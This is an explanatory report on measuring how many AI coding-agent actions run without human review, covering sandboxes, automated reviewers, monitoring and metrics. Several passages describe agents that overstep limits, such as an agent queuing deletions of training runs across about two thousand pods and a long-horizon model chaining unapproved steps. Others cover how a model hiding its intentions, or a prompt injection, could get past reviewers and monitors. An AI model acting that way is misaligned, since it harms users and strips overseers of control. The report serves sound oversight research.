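# Measuring Unreviewed Actions by AI Agents and Setting Incident-Rate Targets

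## How an AI agent comes to act without a person checking

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or operate a web browser. Each use of a tool counts as one action. The most detailed public data are on coding agents, which write and repair software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. One task can take dozens of actions, many of which run without a person checking them first.

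An organisation can assess its use of AI agents by measuring the share of their actions that no person examines before they run, and the rate at which the agents' actions cause harm. Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long set numerical limits on harm, and a company could try to do the same for its agents.

### One task, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness gives it a set of tools, carries out the tool calls it writes, and returns the results. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests" (tests are short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should). The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. After the user's one instruction, the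 model chooses each step using what the previous step returned.

Some of these steps carry more risk than others. Reading a file changes nothing. Before editing a file, Claude Code saves a copy so the user can undo the change. Running the tests executes code, and a command that the agent runs can do whatever the user could do from the same terminal. Saved copies cannot undo actions on remote systems, such as a database or a live website.

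Engineers limit the damage an agent can do by running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts the agent's reach so that it can act freely inside. For a coding agent, the restrictions usually cover folders and network addresses, and Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both kinds. Without network restrictions, a hijacked agent could send out private keys, and without file restrictions, it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. By default, Codex can read files, and it can edit files and run local commands within a designated folder, but it has no network access.

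Suppose the repair needs a software library that is not on the machine. Downloading it would reach outside the sandbox, so the harness holds the action until it is approved or refused. In the simplest setup, the user makes that decision through a permission prompt, which covers only this one action.

The harness keeps a log while the agent works. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine. Codex can also export its records, including approval decisions and blocked network connections, to a company's security systems, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of how its own staff run the agent.

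### Five ways to handle an action

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves the action. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections. Fixing the failing tests would trigger about three prompts, one for each test run and one for the edit.

A standing allow-rule removes some of those prompts. The user or an administrator approves a type of action in advance, often by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt, and the harness then lets matching actions through. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules, not the model, so instructions to the model cannot loosen them. Some rules are narrow, such as one that allows a single test command. But a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can do almost anything.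 *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had a rule this broad.

The third option is automated review, in which a separate AI model (or a fixed rule that blocks certain commands) decides whether an action may run. In Codex, the automated reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, mostly for actions that cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, says this changes the reviewer but gives the agent no new permissions. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, Claude Code's auto mode applies standing rules first, then lets most reading and most edits inside the project pass without review, and sends nearly everything else to a reviewing model called the classifier.

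The reviewers also receive different information. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, and that a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. Without the omitted context, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier lacks the information to distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. OpenAI gives its reviewer the tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning.

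When a reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three blocks in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Both reviewers let some dangerous actions through.

An action can also run inside a sandbox without any person or software deciding whether to allow it. The sandbox limits what the agent can affect, but the agent can still damage whatever the user has put inside it, including the project itself.

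Finally, the user can switch the checks off. In Codex, this setting is called Full Access. In Claude Code, the start-up option has the word "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic advises against using it outside isolated environments. A few safeguards remain even then, such as a prompt before a command that would delete the user's home folder, but the user can turn that prompt off too.

Here is how three steps of the repair job would fare under the usual settings:

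| Arrangement | Running the tests | Editing a project file | Downloading a new library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Person | Person | Person |
| The same, with a standing rule for the test command | Rule | Person | Person |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Second model | No check | Second model |
| Codex, default sandbox | No check | No check | Person |
| Codex with Auto-review | No check | No check | Second model |
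| Either product, checks off | No check | No check | No check |

Most real sessions mix these. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After a refusal, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The proportions vary with the task and with how tightly a company restricts the sandbox.

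An action is unreviewed if no person examined it before it ran, even if a second model approved it. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox ran without any review, human or automated.

### Checking before and checking after

Each of these five arrangements determines in advance whether an action may run. Monitoring works from the log, usually after the action has run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, treats approval before an action and review after it as separate designs. It adds a third, in which the agent runs on its own until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step, brings in a person.

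OpenAI describes how it monitors its own staff's Codex sessions. When security software on a computer reports unusual activity by Codex, a separate AI agent reviews logs of the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any blocked connections. It sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was normal, an honest mistake or something that needs a response.

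Monitoring can detect actions that no reviewer saw. This matters because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where their reviewer never looks, or write a request that looks harmless. The weakness of monitoring is that it happens after the action. The delay hardly matters for an edit to a project file, since a person can read the change an hour later and undo it, which still counts as human review. But once a message has been sent or a customer database deleted, monitoring can only limit the consequences.

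Claude Code's agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. The classifier checks the assignment before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and the finished work. If it finds a problem in the finished work, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

### Why companies stopped asking about every action

At first, Claude Code could read freely but had to ask permission before every write, command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users tired of this within weeks and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. The company's first remedy was a sandbox, which cut prompts by 84%.

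Permission prompts could require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. They also caused delays, because the agent sat idle until someone came back to the screen to answer. Both problems got worse as agents became able to work for longer. An agent that stops every few minutes with a question can't be left to work overnight, for example. Vorwerck (2026) observes in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about business customers, that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

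OpenAI's researchers go further and argue that frequent prompts make agents less safe, because frustrated users switch to Full Access, write very broad allow-rules, or approve commands they do not understand. Both companies sell these agents and gain when the agents work longer, so their case for fewer prompts deserves some suspicion. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic also advertises that business users of auto mode deliver about 25% more finished code changes. Still, users' behaviour supports at least part of the argument, since Anthropic reports in the same announcement that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

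The disagreement is mainly about what automated review replaces. It is plainly better than no checks at all, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for a user who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI followed with Auto-review in the second half of April. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions on 14 August. Users who had already set a different default kept it.

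Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code then made auto mode the starting mode on every plan and provider, adding large companies and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers. It was out by 28 September, the date of *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week, which extends automated review well beyond programming. OpenAI had already made its own automated reviewer easier to switch on. Its 7 August release added a start-up option that hands approvals to the reviewer, so users don't need to edit a settings file (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

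Since version 2.1.302, however, scripted runs of Claude Code, which have no user at the keyboard, start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. An action that needs approval then fails unless a rule or another program approves it. Claude Code also starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

### Two quantities that can move apart

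These changes raise the share of unreviewed actions almost by design, but they do not determine whether the incident rate rises or falls. An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm above a stated severity, and the incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of activity, such as per 10,000 actions.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a month. In March, people review 20,000 of them beforehand, so 80% run without human review. Ten incidents occur, or one per 10,000 actions. In April, the company tightens its sandbox and hands most approvals to an automated reviewer. People now review only 1,000 actions beforehand, so the share without human review rises to 99%, but incidents fall to four.

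In May a director who dislikes the 99% figure orders staff to approve 30,000 actions by hand. The same month, the company gives its agents the password to the live customer database. The staff get thirty times as many approval prompts as in April and approve them without reading them. The unreviewed share falls to 70%, and there are fifteen incidents. A manager who watched only the unreviewed share would have misjudged the risk in both months.

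## What counts as an unreviewed action

The unreviewed share is the number of actions that ran before any person had examined them, divided by the total number of actions the agents took. The figures for the invented company above were easy to calculate because the example specified what counted as an action and who had looked at it. Real logs specify neither, so two careful analysts can get quite different figures from the same log.

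To agree on a rate of unreviewed actions, people need to agree on what counts as one action, which actions belong in the denominator, who or what counts as a reviewer, and whether the review must happen before the action.

### The unit

Tool calls are the obvious unit, since the harness records each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Anthropic used individual calls because it could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same session. But with this unit, agents that work in many small steps dominate the result. If one agent edits a file fifty times and another sends a single contract to a client, the edits almost entirely determine the average.

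The boundaries of a tool call are also somewhat arbitrary. An agent can join several shell commands into one line, and Anthropic has its classifier treat the whole chain as one action. The same commands would count as several actions if the agent sent them separately. So the unreviewed share can change because a new model writes its commands differently, even if the review process stays the same.

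A company could instead count sessions or tasks, and report the share in which no person approved anything. This is easier to explain to a board, but a session with one approval and 400 unreviewed actions would count as reviewed.

Another natural unit for software teams is the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Many of the rest had reviews only from other AI agents, so about 84% had no recorded human review.

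That is less alarming when compared with how people's own pull requests fare. In projects that received both kinds, the counts from Duma and colleagues imply that about 70% of the agents' pull requests had no human review, against 69% of the people's. The records are also a poor guide to what anyone read. A maintainer can study a change and merge it without commenting, and a comment doesn't always mean that someone reviewed the change. More than a third of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent or another automated tool, and many of the rest may have been as short as "thanks".

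Small analysis choices matter a great deal with data like these. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write about reviewing AI-generated code, describes its authors' earlier attempt to measure the change in code review directly. The same data supported opposite conclusions, depending on analysis choices that were all defensible.

The tool call is still the best of these units for measuring unreviewed actions. Pull requests show whether someone checked the code a team ships, but they leave out an agent's other actions, such as sending messages and changing databases.

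### The denominator

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Eighty of them only read files, and nobody reviews those. A person reviews ten of the other twenty. The unreviewed share is 90% if file reads count as actions and 50% if they don't.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and measures autonomy only over "consequential" actions, such as running code or deleting files. This keeps thousands of harmless reads from obscuring the actions that matter. But someone then has to decide which actions are consequential, and reading is not always harmless. For example, an agent that opens a file of passwords obtains them without changing anything.

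OpenAI has published two approval rates for its automated reviewer that cover different sets of actions. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to act outside the sandbox, while the "effective approval rate" across all actions was 99.93%. The larger figure counts every action inside the sandbox as approved, although the reviewer never checked those actions. It is therefore a fair measure of how rarely the agent is refused, but not of how many actions were reviewed.

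Refused actions raise a similar problem because they never ran. A company that wants to know how often its agents attempt something dangerous should count them, but the unreviewed share should exclude them because it covers only actions that took effect. Some actions may also be missing from the log altogether, and changing the denominator won't recover them. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent traffic falls outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. This gap is small, but the missing traffic may not resemble the rest.

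### Who reviews, and when

In this report, an action counts as reviewed only if a person reviewed it. People sometimes approve actions without reading them, but they may also know things that an automated reviewer doesn't. For example, a user who asks an agent to "fix the deployment" may know that a shared database is off limits but not think to say so, and an automated reviewer has no way of finding out.

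*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested how stating the user's rules explicitly affects the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. With the users' original requests, the three reviewers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of the 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Of these actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool results. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the reviewers wrongly approved 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

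Much of the weakness therefore lay in the instructions, which a company can improve. In the meantime, it makes sense to publish two shares, one for actions that no person examined first and one for actions that neither a person nor software examined. The difference between them is the share of actions that only software examined.

It can be hard to tell from a log whether a person was involved in an action. Anthropic had its model Claude judge this for each tool call, then checked some of the judgments by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. One cause was human-written text that the agent was only processing, such as a post it had to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

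Sources disagree about when review must happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It counts approval at set checkpoints, review of actions in batches, and monitoring an agent as it works as human oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) is stricter about actions that nobody can undo, and calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if the agent asks only afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who look only at an agent's output do not reliably catch its errors.

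The two positions are compatible if the rule depends on whether an action can be reversed. A later review would be enough for a file edit, but not for a payment or an email to a customer. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample to be irreversible, so the strict rule would apply to few actions. A company could report both the share of actions that no person examined beforehand and the share that no person had examined by, say, a day later.

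*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an experimental design that falls between reviewing an action before it runs and reviewing it afterward. The command runs first, and an AI reviewer then sees a report of its effects before the system decides whether to keep the result. This is as good as reviewing beforehand if the system can still discard the effects, but it doesn't help with a message that has already left the machine.

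### One log, several figures

OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions shows how much these choices can change the result. The agent took 9,280 of the actions inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then took three of the refused actions to the user.

| Figure | Calculation | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| 92.8% unreviewed by anything | 9,280 ÷ 10,000 | Seeing how much depends on the sandbox and on later monitoring |
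| 99.97% not referred to a person | 9,997 ÷ 10,000 | Estimating how much of people's time the agents take up |
| 99.6% of boundary requests settled without a person | 717 ÷ 720 | Seeing how far automated review has replaced human approval |

A security team should care most about the 92.8%. If nothing examines those actions in advance, the team needs to know what the agent could damage inside the sandbox and whether monitoring would detect it. This figure also changes noticeably when the company changes its safeguards. If OpenAI tightened the sandbox so that 2,000 of the 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, and the reviewer referred the same proportion to users, the share unreviewed by anything would fall from 92.8% to 80%. The share not referred to a person would barely change, from 99.97% to 99.92%.

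The 99.97% figure is more useful for planning staff time. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. That is 240 times as many, close to OpenAI's estimate of roughly 200. The 99.6% figure describes the same saving from the reviewer's side. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this measure, so it can't be used to judge whether the 713 approvals were correct.

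None of the three figures is quite the unreviewed share as defined here. The seven refused actions did not run, and there is no sign in the snapshot that a person examined any of the other 9,993 before they ran, which would make the share 100%. If the three users then allowed the actions they were asked about, the share would be 9,993 out of 9,996, or 99.97% again.

Monitoring coverage would add another figure to the list. OpenAI can truthfully report that it monitors more than 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic even if most actions in that traffic ran without prior review.

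### Hard cases

Some common situations strain the definition.

A user might read and approve a plan, then leave the agent to carry it out in 300 steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats previewing a plan and confirming a step as separate safeguards, and reserves confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Approving the plan is real oversight, perhaps better than clicking through 300 prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans.

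Even so, the 300 steps are unreviewed. The user approved "update the payment module" but never saw the command that the agent chose at step 212. Automated reviewers also misjudge how much an approval covers. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but had treated an earlier statement or approval as consent for more than it covered. It is fairest to count the steps as unreviewed and report how many fell under an approved plan.

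If a standing rule allows any Python command, every command that passes under it is unreviewed, because the person approved the category before the actions existed. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands in June 2026. The company puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules for whole programming languages at another 43%. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

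A rule that allows only one test command comes closer to review, since the user has seen the command's exact text. But the agent may have rewritten the tests since the rule was set, and then the same command runs different code. Each run should still count as unreviewed. The user may not have set the rule, either. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rules can also come from the organisation, from other tools or from a project file that teammates can edit. In the design it describes, a project's allow-rules take effect once the user marks the folder as trusted. A log might then record hundreds of actions as allowed by rule when the user had approved only the folder.

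A single command can affect thousands of machines. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is a small group of programs that run together on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped it. The attempt to stop the processes might count as one action, which would give it no more weight than reading a file. Counting each pod separately would be worse, because a reviewer's single glance would then count as two thousand reviewed actions. It is better to count one action and record its reach with a weight, as described below.

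Actions by sub-agents belong in the same total as the main agent's. If the main agent makes 20 tool calls, of which a person approves five, and its sub-agents make another 180 that nobody examines, the unreviewed share is 75% for the main agent alone and 97.5% for the whole job. A person who approves the hand-off has reviewed only the assignment, not the actions the sub-agent then takes. Anthropic explains that automated review can also go wrong here, because the main agent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's record where the user's would, so whatever the main agent asked for looks authorised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for oversight along the chain to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

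When a person reviews code only after the agent has finished, the agent's actions can seem more reviewed than they were. A coding agent usually executes its code many times before anyone opens the pull request, and those executions are unreviewed even if the reviewer later examines every line of the finished change. The review may protect the product very well, but it comes too late to stop an earlier test run from wiping a database.

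The last case is the hardest because reviewing every action individually would not solve it. Several steps can each look acceptable but together produce something the user would never have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. If a person had approved every step, the share of unreviewed actions would have been zero, even though nobody had reviewed their combined effect. A company that runs agents for hours therefore also needs to count the sessions in which a person or an automated monitor examined the whole sequence of actions.

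### Weighting by consequence

Counting every action equally makes a typo fix as important as a deleted database. A weighted share corrects for this:

weighted unreviewed share = Σ(w × u) ÷ Σw

Here *w* is the weight of an action, *u* is 1 if the action is unreviewed and 0 if a person examined it first, and Σ means the sum over all actions. The weight has to reflect how much harm the action could have done when it ran, because weighting by the harm that followed would turn the measure into a kind of incident rate.

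Suppose an agent takes 9,990 actions of weight 1, all unreviewed, and ten actions of weight 1,000, of which a person reviews five. By count, 9,995 of 10,000 actions are unreviewed, or 99.95%. By weight, 14,990 (9,990 + 5,000) of 19,990 (9,990 + 10,000) is unreviewed, or 75%.

The two versions reward different behaviour. If people reviewed the other five heavy actions, the weighted share would drop from 75% to 50%, while the share by count would hardly change. If they reviewed a thousand of the light actions instead, the share by count would fall by ten percentage points and the weighted share by only five. Some programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* favour the first approach, in which a person signs off the changes that matter and automated checks handle the routine ones. A team with that policy would still have a high unreviewed share by count.

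However, the weighted share depends heavily on the weights. It is 95% if the ten heavy actions have a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, and 55% if they have a weight of 10,000.

Existing scales don't settle the matter, because they were designed for other purposes. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, lists a measure that grades rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. In the example, weighting the light actions at 0.25 and the heavy ones at 1.0 gives 99.8%, almost the same as a plain count. Anthropic has graded harm in flagged sessions from 0, for a fully reversible action confined to the user's workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. If the light actions score 0, they drop out and the example gives 50%.

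Both scales rank harms, but a weight also has to show how many minor actions equal one serious one. A harm graded 10 is surely more than twice as bad as one graded 5. In its study of customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, but it uses the scores to compare actions with one another, not as precise measurements.

The owner of the systems that an agent can reach is probably best placed to set the weights, since the owner would bear the consequences of a mistake. The agent's developer can score millions of actions with a model, but it often can't tell a test database from a live one. The team that runs the agent knows more, but it has an interest in making the figure look good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the organisations that deploy agents the related task of matching human intervention to the risk,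 reversibility and complexity of each action.

Weights also need to reflect the circumstances of an action as well as the type of tool. As Anthropic points out, uploading code can be routine or a serious leak depending on where the code ends up. A workable scheme might have three or four classes, which the owner fixes before counting starts and publishes with the result. The owner should also publish the unweighted share within the top class. That share, five out of ten in the example, doesn't depend on whether a heavy action counts as much as a hundred light ones or ten thousand.

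### Measures that look similar

People often describe agents by their level of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. An approver deals only with obstacles and actions that need a sign-off, and an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

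A level describes an arrangement, so it doesn't determine the unreviewed share, which measures what happened under that arrangement. Two companies can both run agents at the approver level while one agent asks for approval on one action in ten and the other on one in a thousand. The approver may not be human, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. They also concede that an agent may struggle to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

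Their proposed test measures the least user involvement that an agent needs, whereas the unreviewed share measures how much review it actually got. In the test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and the testers then add more and more user involvement until it succeeds often enough.

The OECD has a simpler scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. It has four levels: the system only makes recommendations, acts once a person approves ("human-in-the-loop"), acts unless a person steps in ("on-the-loop"), or acts with no human involvement ("out-of-the-loop"). These labels fit individual actions better than whole products, because a single coding session can involve several of them. For instance, an agent may edit files freely while the user watches, then wait for permission to download a library.

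Another common measure is how long an agent works before it stops or someone interrupts it. Anthropic measured a median of about 45 seconds in Claude Code around the start of 2026. Working time is a poor measure of review because a faster model finishes sooner and so appears less autonomous, even though nobody has checked any more of its work. Counting interruptions is also a poor measure, since a user who watches fifty actions closely and finds nothing wrong has reviewed all fifty without interrupting.

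Lassiter and Bent also list a rate of human interventions per step, which comes closer. But it combines approvals with rollbacks and other corrections, so a rise might mean that people are reviewing more or that the agent is making more mistakes.

Finally, Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures for comparing agent designs in the laboratory. Their agents label all data as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or public, and a fixed policy checks the labels before each tool call. For example, an agent needs a person's approval to take a consequential action based on an untrusted email. The "human-in-the-loop load" is the total number of calls that fail the policy check, and so would need approval, across all the tasks that the agent completes. The "task completion rate at *k*", written TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* such calls per task.

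Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes the first with no calls that need approval, the second with one and the third with three, and it fails the fourth. The load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. Allowing more approvals would not raise TCR further, because the agent fails the fourth task regardless.

An agent can score better on these measures through clever planning. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of asking for approval of each job. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in settings such as banking and travel, an agent that planned around the policy in this way cut the load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design. Under the definition used here, the ten jobs would still be unreviewed, because the user examined the email and not the actions.

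The load also counts approvals that the policy would require in a test, and the researchers assume that a person grants every one. It leaves out failed tasks, in which the agents often repeated calls that broke the policy. A company counting its own unreviewed actions has to include its agents' failures and check whether a person actually reviewed the actions that were approved. The policy also guards only against hostile or leaked data. If an agent misunderstood a trusted instruction and deleted the wrong folder, it would not break the policy, so the deletion would be an unreviewed action that the load doesn't include.

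## What companies measure and publish about agents' autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the logs needed to count unreviewed actions, and both published figures from them during 2026. OpenAI's figures do not include the share of actions that went unreviewed. Anthropic's come closer, but most of them measure something related to review, such as whether a person was involved in the work at all.

### Human involvement in customers' agents

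Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents that customers had built on its models has the widest sample. Of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement.

These are Claude's judgments, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the customers' calls themselves.

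Involvement is also a much weaker condition than review. A person who gives an agent instructions throughout a session is involved, even if they never look at a command before it runs.

The unreviewed share of actions could be higher or lower than the 27% left after subtracting 73% from 100%. Claude tends to detect human involvement where there was none, which would make the true share higher. But a customer's staff may check the agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see, which would make it lower.

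Anthropic also can't always tell whether an action was real or a test. It doesn't know whether the trades that some agents ordered went through, and it believes that many of the most alarming calls, such as apparent data thefts, were security tests. The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample, some of which may have had no effect on anyone.

The share of calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. People seem to be least involved where errors are probably hardest to spot, and the 73% average does not show this.

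### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

For Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, with no manual approval at all. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

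Anthropic explains the two seemingly contradictory trends as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Users who had simply stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. If an agent is about to edit the wrong file, a new user might see the permission prompt and refuse, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off might notice the edit as it happens and stop the agent. Both users catch the mistake, but the log records an interruption only for the second.

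That is probably part of the explanation, though users interrupted for various reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, again sorted by Claude, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. The most experienced users may have been unusual to begin with. The auto-approve data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early February must have averaged more than five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

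About 91% of experienced users' turns ran without an interruption, but the log doesn't record whether the user was watching closely or doing something else.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

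A separate Anthropic analysis of coding sessions points to the same division of labour. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. These figures don't measure how much users checked, because a user could let Claude choose every command and still read each one before it ran.

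The February study covers a period before auto mode existed, when sessions on full auto-approve had no second model acting in the user's place. Anthropic's later data measure settings instead. They show that 25% of interactive sessions started with checks switched off, and that 49.5% of active command-line users had their own standing rule for shell commands.

The 25% covers all interactive sessions, while the 40% in February covers only the most experienced users, so the lower figure isn't a fall. The 49.5% is a share of users, and a user whose rule lets through one command a month counts as much as one whose rule lets through thousands, so the figure can't be converted into a share of actions.

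### Agents in the companies' own research

OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of how far AI had taken over their own research on 6 and 17 September 2026, respectively. Anthropic's came days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic argued the public should know as much as possible of what the laboratories know.

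Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI does, the oversight of its agents, and the division of computing power. The company measured AI's share of research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and documents for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

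Claude "led" about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of "AI collaborates" or above, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

Under the definition of "leads", a person still checks the AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition: the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". An AI-led task could therefore contain hundreds of unreviewed actions and still end with human approval. Bodkin and colleagues object that the definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

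The jump from 1% to 26% also needs careful interpretation. If much of the work in February was just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest change in working habits could have moved a lot of it across. Claude, the company's own model, did the grading, so a change in how it applies the levels would look like a change in the work.

Anthropic reports figures for two automated oversight systems. One checks agents' actions before they run. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. The other examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority, go to a person.

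So this system sends people one in every 2,000 transcripts that it flags. This ratio isn't enough to calculate the unreviewed share, because engineers also read some of their own agents' work, which the 50 transcripts don't include. But it does show how much review depends on the sorting software. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* observes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks, but not how often those examples pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. A monitor could flag nearly every attack and still leave most of them among the 99,950 transcripts that the system doesn't send to people.

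OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly reports how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

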